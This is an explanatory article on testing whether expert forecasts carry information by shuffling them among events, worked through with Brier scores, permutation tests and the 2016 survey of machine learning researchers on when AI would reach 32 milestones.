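# Testing whether expert forecasts carry information by randomly reassigning them to events

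## What random reassignment tests

Random reassignment tests whether an expert's forecasts contain knowledge about particular events. Once the outcomes are known, a researcher scores the accuracy of the probabilities the expert gave to a set of events. She then randomly reassigns the same probabilities among the same events and scores the result. An expert who knew which events were more likely should score clearly better than the random assignment. If the two scores are about equal, the way the expert matched probabilities to events did little or nothing to improve accuracy.

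Random reassignment is useful because forecasters can score well without knowing which event will come first. Suppose one of ten events will happen. An expert who has a good sense of the overall pace can give each event a 10% chance and earn an excellent score without knowing which one it will be. A forecaster who stays close to 50% also avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes, and so can beat a bolder colleague who knows just as little. The final score alone doesn't distinguish either forecaster from an expert who knew which event would come first.

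### How the score works

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, usually by some fixed date. The outcome is 1 if the event happened by then and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_N − o_N)²]

Here N is the number of events, f is a forecast and o is the matching outcome. A forecast of 0.7 adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who says 0.5 for everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. The expert who said 10% ten times gets nine terms of 0.01 and one of 0.81, which average 0.09.

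The name comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. Halving them gives the version above, which Yates (1982) also uses in *External Correspondence*. In one of Brier's examples, a set of ten actual rain forecasts, it rained three times. The forecaster's halved score was about 0.095. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, the best possible result for a constant forecast. Forecasting 0.2 every time, Brier's figure for what past climate might suggest, would have scored 0.22. Brier wanted forecasters to get credit for the small improvement from 0.22 to 0.21. He argued that someone who foresees a wetter spell than usual deserves it, even if they can't tell one occasion in that spell from another.

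The *level* of a set of forecasts is how likely, or how soon, the forecaster rates the events on average. The *ordering* is which events the forecaster rates as more likely, or sooner, than others. Raising the forecast from 0.2 to 0.3 on all ten occasions changes the level but creates no ordering. Lowering the score from 0.21 to 0.095 required ordering, with higher forecasts on the wet occasions than on the dry ones, whether by skill or by luck.

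Getting the overall level of forecasts right takes some knowledge. Yates uses the example of loan defaults, where a banker will have a fair idea of the usual rate and a layperson probably none. But he treats the ability to distinguish individual occasions as a separate matter, and closer to "the heart of forecasting skill". In his own experiment, participants tended to answer 0.5 when they felt they knew little about an event, yet how much they thought they knew had very little to do with how well they forecast. So a cautious forecaster may know more than their forecasts suggest, or a confident one less, and the only way to find out is to compare the forecasts with what happened.

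### What a shuffle keeps and what it breaks

The random reassignment baseline, or shuffle for short, is the score that the same set of forecasts gets when a researcher randomly reassigns them to the events. The technique is established in weather forecasting. *Understanding forecast verification statistics* (Mason, 2008) describes a procedure in which the researcher puts the forecasts in random order, pairs them with the observations, computes the score, and repeats these steps, typically a few thousand times. Reordering the observations instead is equivalent.

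Randomly reassigning an expert's forecasts changes only which probability goes with which event. The probabilities keep the same average and the same mix of extreme and moderate values, and the number of events that happened stays the same. The shuffled forecasts therefore benefit as much as the originals from a good average level or from caution, so these benefits cancel out when the two are compared. For the expert who said 10% ten times, every shuffle scores 0.09, the same as the original. The difference is zero, as it should be for someone who didn't rate any event as more likely than another.

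Reshuffling the real numbers also avoids having to assume the shape of their distribution. Mason illustrates this with thirty years of seasonal rainfall in Brisbane, where the forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the rain that fell. A textbook formula that assumes bell-shaped data gave a 2.8% probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance. But Brisbane's rainfall is lopsided, with a few very wet seasons. Reshuffling the actual figures kept that lopsidedness and gave a probability about twice as high, so the formula had overstated the evidence for the forecasts.

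### Four events, worked in full

Suppose an expert gives four events, A, B, C and D, the probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Only A and B happen. There are 24 ways to assign the probabilities to the events, but the score depends only on which two go to A and B. That leaves six cases, each covering four of the 24 assignments.

| Probabilities on A and B | Squared gaps, added up | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
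| 0.9 and 0.7 (the expert's own) | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 + 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.49 + 0.09 = 1.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.09 = 1.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.49 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.49 = 2.60 | 0.65 |

The six scores average 0.35, and the expert scored 0.05, so randomly reassigning the forecasts worsens the score by 0.30 on average. That is a very large difference, given that anyone can score 0.25 by forecasting 50% for every event. But it is weak evidence that the expert's forecasts carry information, because assigning the same four numbers to the events at random would match the expert's score one time in six.

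If the expert lowers every forecast by 0.1, to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the score worsens slightly, to 0.06. The average score across the shuffles worsens by the same amount, to 0.36. The gap is still 0.30 and the chance of doing as well by luck is still one in six, because the change lowered all the forecasts equally and kept their order.

Mason gives a two-event example in which the test does not distinguish a bolder forecaster from a more cautious one. Forecaster A gives 10% to an event that does not happen and 90% to one that does, while forecaster B gives 20% and 80%. A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.04, so A did better. But two forecasts can be assigned to two events in only two ways, and both forecasters chose the better one, so each had a 50% probability of doing as well by chance. Shuffling does affect their scores differently, raising A's by an average of 0.40 and B's by 0.30. Mason criticizes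 the method for giving both forecasters the same probability. That is a fair criticism if the aim is an overall verdict on the forecasts, but the method is intended to work this way when the aim is only to test whether a forecaster had the events in the right order.

### The permutation test

In a *permutation test*, the researcher scores the real assignment of forecasts to events and every possible reassignment, or a large random sample of reassignments if there are many. The permutation p-value is the share of reassignments that score at least as well as the real assignment. In the four-event case it is 1/6, or about 0.17.

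The null hypothesis, the explanation that the test might rule out, is that how the expert assigned probabilities to events had nothing to do with which events happened. This can be true even of an expert with an excellent sense of the overall pace of events. A small p-value makes the null hypothesis hard to believe, but a large one does not establish it, since the expert may have known something and the list may have been too short to show it. The statistician Ronald Fisher wrote in his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, quoted in Emory University's *Milk, Tea, and Statistics*, that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved".

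Fisher's own illustration has the same structure as the four-event case. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), a reprint of his account, a woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order, and she has to sort them into the two groups. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone with no such ability gets everything right one time in 70. With three cups of each kind, the chance would be one in 20, exactly the 5% that researchers customarily allow. With two of each kind, as in the four-event case, even a perfect result falls well short of that standard. Longer lists also leave room for mistakes. With eight cups, 17 of the 70 choices have at least three of each kind right, so a result that good is far too likely by chance to count as evidence. With twelve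 cups, only 37 of the 924 choices, or 4%, have at least five of each kind right, so she can get one cup of each kind wrong and still meet the 5% standard.

Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests*, point out that the experimenter put the cups of tea in random order himself, so the one-in-70 chance holds whatever habits or preferences the woman has. They call this a "randomization test" and reserve "permutation test" for data that no experimenter randomized. Testing expert forecasts falls into the second category because nobody randomized which events would happen. The calculation therefore assumes that the events are *exchangeable*, meaning that one could swap them without changing what an uninformed forecaster would expect.

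Fisher saw that the test can go badly wrong if some other difference separates the cups. If every milk-first cup also had sugar in it and no other cup did, the woman would group the sweet cups together and be either entirely right or entirely wrong. She would then succeed completely in half of all trials instead of one in 70. Something similar could happen with the four events. Suppose that A and B are nearly the same event, that C and D are too, and that an expert has noticed only this. He gives one pair high numbers and the other pair low ones. If exactly one pair happens, he gets a perfect ordering half the time, so a calculated chance of one in six is too low by a factor of three.

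The choice of shuffles can also distort the result. Hemerik and Goeman show that a permutation test needs a complete family of shuffles, including the one that leaves everything in place, and they warn that using a selected subset can make a lucky result look much rarer than it is. For example, requiring every probability to move to a different event leaves only nine of the 24 shuffles in the four-event case. The average score then rises from 0.35 to 0.45, and the share of shuffles with a perfect score falls from one in six to one in nine, so the expert looks better on both measures even though the forecasts haven't changed. The distortion of the average shrinks as the number of events grows, but it is avoidable.

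Even a sound p-value measures only how sure one can be that the forecasts have some ordering. It is a poor guide to how strong that ordering is or whether the forecasts were useful. Mason illustrates this with Finley's tornado forecasts, using slightly rounded figures. In about 2,800 forecasts, Finley predicted 100 tornadoes; 50 occurred, and he had predicted 30 of those. The probability of getting 30 or more hits by chance is around 1 in 10³², so he plainly knew something about when tornadoes occur. People still cite his forecasts as bad ones because he was wrong 90 times, while someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been wrong 50 times. His forecasts had real ordering, but their level was poor because he predicted twice as many tornadoes as occurred.

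AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers to estimate when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a human. Levermore (2023) scored their median forecasts at 0.21, then randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones once and got a score of 0.31.

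## Turning expert answers into probabilities and outcomes

A shuffle needs one probability and one yes-or-no outcome for each event, and the 2016 survey supplies neither. The researchers answered in years, so Levermore had to convert the years into probabilities at a chosen date. The survey described each ability in only a sentence or two, so he also had to decide whether AI had reached it. A careful person could have made many of these choices differently.

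### What the survey asked

For the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between early May and late June 2016, 352 (21%) replied. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 years in a sample of those who did not reply.

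Each researcher saw only four of the 32 milestones, drawn at random. Between 24 people (for StarCraft) and 52 people (for working out the physical laws of a virtual world) considered each milestone. So no researcher put all 32 in order, and four answers are too few to test anyone individually. Levermore scored the median forecast for each milestone. These medians come from different but overlapping groups, so any ordering in them reflects the field as a whole.

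The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", and defined that as the point when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would want to. Some researchers got a *fixed-probabilities question*, which asked in how many years the task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The others got a *fixed-years question*, which asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper gives the middle date as 25 years, but the question text and the results that AI Impacts published both have 20.)

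Someone with a settled view would give matching answers to the two questions, but the two groups' answers differed. For composing a song good enough for the US top 40, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was a 50% chance within 10 years, while the median researcher in the other group gave a 27.5% chance within 10 years. The gap was wider for beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. The first group gave a 50% chance within 8.5 years, and the second gave a 10% chance within 10 years.

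AI Impacts concluded that people consistently give later forecasts when they get the fixed-years question. Levermore checked ten milestones and disagreed with "consistently". The published medians support him. On the other question, fifteen milestones have a median 50% date of exactly 10 years, so the two questions can be compared directly. The fixed-years group's median probability within 10 years was below 50% for seven of these milestones, exactly 50% for five, and above 50% for three. The overall tendency towards later forecasts is real, though. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found it again in surveys from 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 34 years away on the fixed-years question and 17 years away on the other question.

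The question's wording changes the order of the forecasts as well as how late they are. The change in order matters more here, because a shuffle tests order and not level. On the fixed-probabilities question, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 7 years and to transcribe noisy speech as well as a typical person in 10. On the fixed-years question, researchers gave the essay a 25% chance within 10 years and transcription a 65% chance. If the respondents split about evenly between the two wordings, each of these medians comes from only a dozen to two dozen answers, so some reversals are probably noise. Even so, a result for one wording may not hold for the other.

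Levermore used only the fixed-probabilities answers because he was writing in early 2023 and the earliest date in the fixed-years question was mid-2026.

### From years to probabilities

Levermore judged outcomes as of February 2023, which he put at 6.5 years after the survey. A feasible task is one that a lab could complete within a year, so he reasoned that anything feasible at 5.5 years should have appeared in public by 6.5 years. He therefore used the forecasts for 5.5 years. The extra year mattered because at least one of his outcome judgments rests on ChatGPT, which came out during that year, in November 2022.

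He then rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had stated. For writing simple Python code, the median dates were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. At 5.5 years, only the 10% date had passed, so the forecast became 10%. For four milestones, the 10% date had not passed yet, and he rounded those up to 10%. That left 24 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one, winning the World Series of Poker, at 90%.

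Rounding treats very different forecasts as equal. The experts gave phone banking a 50% chance after 6 years and winning the Putnam mathematics competition a 50% chance after 35 years, but both are rounded to 10%. Rounding can also turn small differences between forecasts into large ones. The experts gave folding laundry a 50% chance after exactly 5.5 years, so it keeps its 50%, while phone banking, half a year later, drops to 10%. They gave poker a 90% chance after exactly 5.5 years too, so with a cut-off of 5.4 years, laundry would fall to 10% and poker to 50%.

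Rounding also lowers the expected number of achievements. The rounded forecasts add up to 6.8, but Levermore got about nine when he estimated the chances by eye from the same dates. He acknowledged that rounding penalizes the experts unfairly and that a full probability curve for each milestone would be better.

The simplest improvement is a straight line between the stated points. For Python code, the 5.5-year cut-off lies 2.5 years into the seven-year gap between the 10% and 50% dates:

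10% + 40% × (5.5 − 3) / (10 − 3) ≈ 24%

For the four milestones whose 10% date falls after the cut-off, the line can start from zero at the time of the survey, which gives the Putnam competition a probability of 3.7%. Across all 32 milestones, this method gives 9.2 expected achievements, close to Levermore's estimate by eye. It produces 15 different probabilities, compared with three from rounding, and puts phone banking at 43%.

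People who answer in years tend to give round numbers, and 15 of the 32 median 50% dates are exactly 10 years. Thirteen of those also have a 10% date of exactly 5 years. A straight line gives all thirteen the same probability of 14%, so for two-fifths of the list, these forecasts don't indicate which event would come first.

The surveys' own analysis uses a smoother method, fitting a *gamma curve* to each respondent's three answers and then averaging the curves. A gamma curve gives the chance that something has happened by a given time. It starts at zero, rises towards 100%, and has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time. The fit minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Fitting a single gamma curve to the three median answers for Python code gives about 22% at 5.5 years, close to the straight-line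 result.

In other cases the curve introduces differences that are hard to defend. The experts' median 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 5, 10 and 20 years for the top-40 song, and 5, 10 and 15 years for assembling any LEGO set. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives both events a 14% chance of happening within 5.5 years. Gamma curves fitted to the medians give the song roughly 15% and the LEGO set roughly 10%. The song comes out likelier because its 90% date is *later*, which stretches the whole curve, including the early part where the experts gave both events the same dates.

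Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, traces this kind of distortion to the number of parameters in the fitted curve. A curve with two parameters can pass through any two points but generally not through three. When the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two answers closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves that pass through all three answers and found that they barely changed the averages across respondents. This is reassuring for the surveys' headline dates, but less so for a test that depends on small differences between milestones at an early date, where the 10% answer matters most.

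The method of combining respondents' answers mattered more than the type of curve. For every question he plotted, the median probability in the early years was lower than the mean, because a minority with very short timelines raised the mean. Averaging the years themselves gives useless results. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. Some respondents had written "never", which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues entered as 100 million years. They also corrected answers like "2033" to 10 years, and dropped 555 answers in which the probability of a milestone fell over time.

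Fitting individual answers has an advantage over working from medians because it can separate milestones whose medians are tied. Grace and colleagues fitted everyone's answers to both questions in the 2016 survey. For the fifteen milestones with a median of 10 years, the fitted 50% dates run from 7.8 years for transcription to 14.8 years for working out physical laws. But part of that spread comes from the fixed-years group, so it reflects a mixture of the two wordings. Straight lines are better for testing the published medians because they pass through all three answers and anyone can check them by hand.

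### Deciding what happened

Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. He called his judgments somewhat subjective and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15. Readers challenged several of his judgments, and most of the disagreements are about how to interpret a few words of the milestone.

It can be unclear whether an AI has met a milestone's human standard. The StarCraft milestone requires beating the best human players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. In 2019 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, ranked above 99.8% of human players. That is enough if "the best" means strong professionals, but not if it means the champions. AlphaStar also received information about the game in a more convenient form than video. But DeepMind had limited how fast it could act, and without that limit it might have beaten anyone. Levermore first counted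 the milestone as achieved, then changed his mind within days.

The standard for transcription is a typical human listening to varied accents in a noisy place. OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers in English, and Levermore argued that a typical person does worse than a professional. But that comparison may not hold for noisy speech, which is harder to transcribe than clear speech. One reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording with mixed accents and thought it did worse than a typical human would. Levermore, by contrast, marked translation as not achieved, relying partly on three bilingual friends who thought they still translated web pages better than AI did. Another judge counted it as achieved after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. The friends' opinions and the quick tests are both weak evidence.

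Other disputes concern what the system may use. In the Python milestone, a system writes code for a simple algorithm like quicksort, "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. By 2023 language models wrote such code easily, but their training data included public code for quicksort itself. If "given only" covers training, they failed. Levermore took it to cover only what the system receives when it does the task, and pointed out that nobody would read "given a video of the screen" as a limit on how a StarCraft program may train. That is a fair reading of the words, but the milestone seems designed to test whether a system could work out an algorithm from examples, and a model can't show that by writing an algorithm that appeared many times in its training data.

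The case for the related sorting milestone is even weaker. The milestone requires a system that *learns* to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore's evidence was a sorting program that was faster than standard ones on up to a billion numbers, but the milestone isn't about speed.

One milestone requires an explanation of a machine's moves, in "any" computer game that machines play well, that feels concise and complete to a layman. Levermore initially said no, but changed his answer to yes after ChatGPT explained its own Scrabble moves and gave a clear account of an Atari game he had asked it to imagine. Neither trial shows that ChatGPT can identify why another program made a move. But the milestone only requires that the explanation *feel* complete, so a plausible story may be enough.

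Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, disagreed with Levermore about another milestone that includes the word "all", which is to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. In *Atari early* (2020), she thought the task was more likely than not feasible because DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human benchmark on the 57 games that researchers normally use. Researchers had picked 50 of those games more or less at random from a longer list, so success on them suggested that the remaining games were within reach. Levermore marked the milestone as not achieved three years later. Grace was less sure about poker, which Levermore counted as a success. An AI system had beaten elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019, but the World Series of Poker includes other forms of the game. Poker is the only milestone with a 90% forecast, so that judgment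 matters more than usual.

The largest problem is that the experts forecast what would be feasible, which nobody can observe directly. Levermore looked for public achievements instead, and he noted that this made his count conservative. The clearest example is the video game Angry Birds. The experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to beat the best human players within 4 years and a 90% chance within 6. It hadn't happened by 2023, but Levermore suspected that no major lab had seriously tried. If so, the experts may have been right about feasibility even though their forecast was scored as a miss.

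This undercount is larger for some items on the list than for others. Companies have good reasons to build and advertise systems that answer questions or write code, but few reasons to build one that masters a fading mobile game. Judging by public achievements therefore favors forecasters who expected commercially useful abilities to come first, even though the survey told them to ignore what labs would choose to do.

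The school essay shows the same gap over a few weeks. Levermore found no public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks. One history teacher had given two such essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A philosophy professor had called a paper the best in his class before the student admitted to using ChatGPT, but nobody could say how much of it the student had written. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger writer, in March 2023, and must have had it working before Levermore's February cut-off. Scott Alexander judged the same milestones separately in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, and wrote that AI had started writing high school essays the year before. He has the stronger case under the survey's definition of "feasible".

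### The forecasts and outcomes together

The table gives the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question, both conversions at 5.5 years, and Levermore's outcome judgments as of February 2023. Milestones with identical dates share a row. An asterisk marks a judgment that someone has disputed or doubted on the grounds above.

| Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Rounded | Straight line | Achieved | Not achieved |
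|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | 90% | World Series of Poker* | |
| 2, 4, 6 | 50% | 80% | | Angry Birds |
| 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 50% | 70% | Grouping images of unseen objects | |
| 3, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | Sorting long lists*; factoid questions | |
| 2, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | | StarCraft*; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play |
| 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | 50% | | Folding laundry |
| 3, 6, 10 | 10% | 43% | | Phone banking |
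| 2, 7, 15 | 10% | 38% | | High-school essay* |
| 3, 7, 15 | 10% | 35% | | Translation* |
| 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10% | 26% | | Go with human amounts of training |
| 3, 10, 20 | 10% | 24% | Simple Python code* | |
| 4.5, 8, 20 | 10% | 21% | | Recognizing an object seen once |
| 4, 10, 17.5 | 10% | 20% | Questions without definite answers | |
| 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | Open-ended factual questions; explaining game moves* | Translating speech from subtitled films; reading aloud; random computer game; all Atari games*; LEGO |
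| 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | Video from a new angle; transcription* | 5 km race; top-40 song; song in an artist's style; laws of a virtual world |
| 10, 20, 50 | 10% | 5.5% | | Newly discovered language |
| 10, 30, 50 | 10% | 5.5% | | Bestselling fiction |
| 10, 50, 90 | 10% | 5.5% | | Publishable theorems |
| 15, 35, 55 | 10% | 3.7% | | Putnam competition |

The rounded forecasts and these outcomes reproduce Levermore's Brier score of 0.21.

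### What to fix in advance

A tester who has already seen the scores can, even unintentionally, make these choices in a way that gives a preferred answer. Testers can avoid this by writing down the rules before computing anything.

The cut-off should follow from the question and the date of the test. If the conversion involves rounding, the cut-off should also not fall exactly on popular answers such as 5 or 10 years, because the conversion of several forecasts would then depend on a difference of a few weeks. If the survey asked about feasibility and the judges will look for public achievements, the rules should state how much time to allow between the two. Levermore's one year is reasonable, but it doesn't help with tasks that no lab attempts. A tester could drop those tasks, provided that someone who hasn't seen the forecasts decides which they are.

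The main analysis should use one conversion, and straight-line interpolation is a sensible default. Rounding and fitted curves can serve as checks. The rules should also specify which version of the question the test uses. Where both versions are available, the test is worth running on each, because the experts' ordering differs between them.

The people who judge the outcomes should see the milestone descriptions and the evidence but not the forecasts. Levermore handled both the forecasts and the outcomes. There is no sign that this swayed him, but someone who knows that experts gave poker a 90% chance may be quicker to accept a six-player game as meeting the milestone. It helps if two people agree on what phrases such as "given only" and "all Atari games" mean before they look for evidence, and then judge separately.

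Honest judges will still disagree, so the test needs a strict and a lenient set of outcomes as well as the main one. For the 2016 milestones, a strict set could remove the five achievements marked with an asterisk, leaving five. A lenient set could add the four disputed failures, making 14. The strict count is below Levermore's range of 7 to 15 because every disputed milestone is counted as a failure, which he presumably thought unlikely.

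## What each comparison forecast can and cannot show

The experts' score of 0.21 means little without a comparison. Other ways of forecasting the same 32 milestones score from 0.215 to 0.36, so the experts can look excellent or mediocre depending on which one a tester picks. The choice also determines what the comparison tests.

### Forecasts that use no knowledge

The simplest comparison is to give every milestone a 50% chance, which scores 0.25 on any list. Papers that test AI forecasting systems often mention this baseline, including *AIA Forecaster* (2025). The experts beat it, but so would almost anyone who expected AI to miss most of the milestones. Ten of the 32 milestones were achieved, so giving all 32 the same probability beats 0.25 as long as that probability is between 12.5% and 50% (a new calculation).

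A forecaster who picks every probability at random between 0 and 100% does worse, scoring 1/3 on average. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, lists this score, and Levermore gives the same figure. If an event doesn't happen, the squared gap is the square of the probability picked, which averages 1/3. If it does happen, the average is the same by symmetry.

Picking at random among 10%, 50% and 90%, the only forecasts left after Levermore's rounding, gives an average squared gap of (0.81 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.36. But this method would give a 90% chance to about eleven milestones, while the rounded expert forecasts include only one 90%. Randomly reassigning the experts' own rounded forecasts gives 0.27, averaged over all possible reassignments (a new calculation; Levermore's 0.31 came from a single reassignment). So more than half of the difference between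 0.36 and the experts' 0.21 comes from how often they gave each forecast, and would be there even if they had no idea which milestones would come first.

### Stretching and shrinking the dates

Levermore also compared the experts' scores with what they would have scored if they had multiplied or divided every predicted waiting time by 1.2 or 1.5. Scaling all the forecasts by the same number keeps the milestones in the same order, so this comparison tests whether the forecasts were too early or too late overall, but not whether their order was right.

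His published scores are slightly inconsistent. For dates 1.5 times later, AI Impacts' posting of the article gives 0.26 in the summary and 0.27 in the list of results, while another posting gives 0.26 in both places. The 0.26 is probably left over from the first version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), in which the experts scored 0.19. He then changed his mind about StarCraft and explaining game moves, which raised most of the scores.

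The table shows his figures beside new calculations based on his dates and outcome judgments. In the straight-line column, a forecast stays at 90% after the 90% date.

| Experts' dates | Levermore's score | Recalculated, rounded | Recalculated, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.218 |
| As given | 0.21 | 0.213 | 0.216 |
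| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.230 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.253 | 0.246 |

For the later dates, the difference seems to come from scoring the actual and stretched forecasts by different rules. When a milestone's 10% date fell after the cut-off, Levermore counted the experts' actual forecast as 10%. His scores of 0.25 and 0.27 can be reproduced only if the stretched forecasts drop to 0% in the same situation, which gives a full squared gap of 1 whenever the milestone then happens. Applying the same rule to both roughly halves the penalty for later dates. His scores for the sooner dates are harder to explain, since neither rule reproduces them.

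Rounding causes another problem here because it disturbs the ordering. When the dates are stretched by a factor of 1.5, every milestone except poker ends up at 10%, so the score is worse both because the forecasts are lower and because they no longer distinguish most milestones from each other. The version that uses straight lines mostly avoids this. In that version, the experts' own dates still score best of the five, but dates 20% later score almost the same.

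Levermore concluded that readers should move slightly away from estimates more than 1.5 times earlier or later than the experts'. That seems about right as a conclusion about pace, but only because the recommended move is slight. All 32 milestones depend on how fast AI research moved overall between 2016 and 2023, so matching the pace is closer to one good guess than to 32. The comparison can't show whether the experts knew which milestones would come first, because stretching the dates of a panel that got the order badly wrong could also worsen its score.

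### The base-rate forecast

Constant forecasts get harder to beat as they approach the *base rate*, the share of the events that happened. Write b for the base rate and p for a probability given to every event. A share b of the events then have a squared gap of (1 − p)² and the rest have a gap of p², which works out as:

Brier score of a constant = b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The second term disappears when p equals b, so the *base-rate forecast* scores b(1 − b), the best score any constant forecast can get. For the 2016 milestones, b is 10/32, or 31%, and the score is 0.3125 × 0.6875 = 0.215. The experts' unrounded score is 0.2125, which is better by about 0.002.

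That lead is too small to carry any weight. If Levermore had counted the high-school essay as achieved, as Scott Alexander did, the experts would have scored 0.238 against 0.226 for the new base rate, and would have lost. With straight lines instead of rounding they lose by 0.001 even on Levermore's own outcome judgments. And in the first version of his article they were ahead by 0.027, so two changed judgments out of 32 removed nearly the whole lead. (Apart from the 0.19 in that first version, these are all new calculations.)

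The comparison with the base-rate forecast is also unfair to the experts in one respect, because nobody in 2016 knew that ten milestones would happen. A fairer constant is the experts' average forecast, which anyone with the survey could have used. After rounding, that average is 21%, which is 10 percentage points below the base rate, so the formula adds 0.1² = 0.01 and the constant scores 0.225. The experts beat that score by 0.012. But the average is this low largely because of rounding down. With straight lines, it is 29%, and the experts and the constant both score 0.216.

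According to Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, the meteorologist Clayton complained in 1889 that a colleague's measure of skill used event frequencies from the forecast period instead of an earlier one. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, reports scores for both kinds of rate as forecasts of whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. About 84% of earlier trials had been completed, and forecasting that figure for every trial scored 0.193. Forecasting 75%, the rate among the 675 trials themselves, scored 0.185. Weather services and trial registries have long records from which to take an earlier rate, but the 2016 survey had no earlier list of AI milestones, so its own average has to be used instead.

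Because b(1 − b) depends on the base rate, scores from lists with different base rates aren't comparable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with 50 questions where the event happens half the time and 50 where it happens 5% of the time. A constant forecast at the right rate scores 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but only matches the constant on the first group, and scores 0.125 overall. Another only matches the constant on the rare events but gets 0.15 on the first group, and scores about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster looks better, although predicting rare events perfectly is arguably the greater achievement. Similarly, 0.10 would be a poor score on a list of only the rare events, while 0.21 just beats a constant on the AI milestones.

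*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) shows how much the choice of constant forecast can matter. Li and colleagues gave six language models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On questions settled after the models' training data ended, the base-rate forecast scored about 0.216, almost the same as its score on the AI milestones. The smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234, so it beat a forecast of 50% on every question but lost to the base rate. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, beating the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033. Each model answered more than 1,100 of these questions, enough for Li and colleagues to show that the Claude models' leads were larger than chance would explain, though they still described the models as barely beating the base rate. The experts' lead over the base rate was a tenth the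 size of the Claude models' leads and came from 32 milestones.

### Why a shuffle is easier to beat than a constant

Shuffling the experts' forecasts among the milestones gives an average Brier score of 0.27, while using the experts' average forecast for every milestone gives 0.225. Neither method contains any information about which milestone would happen. The shuffled forecasts score worse because they still differ from one another, and differences unrelated to the outcomes make the Brier score worse on average.

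Randomly reassigning forecasts that differ produces a larger squared error, on average, than using their mean for every event. Suppose a forecaster has one forecast of 10% and one of 50%, and assigns them to two events by tossing a coin. If an event happens, its squared error is 0.81 or 0.25, an average of 0.53, compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 30%. If it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.01 or 0.25, an average of 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the 30% forecast. Random assignment does worse by 0.04 in both cases because, with squaring, the worse forecast adds more error than the better one removes.

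For the 2016 milestones, randomly reassigning the experts' forecasts gives a score that is on average 0.042 worse than forecasting their own average for every milestone. The experts' actual assignment scored 0.055 better than random reassignment, so it beat the constant forecast by 0.012 (each number is rounded separately). These are new calculations, and the next section gives the algebra. Forecasts need only some information in their ordering to beat the shuffle, but to beat the constant, that information must improve the score by more than the spread worsens it.

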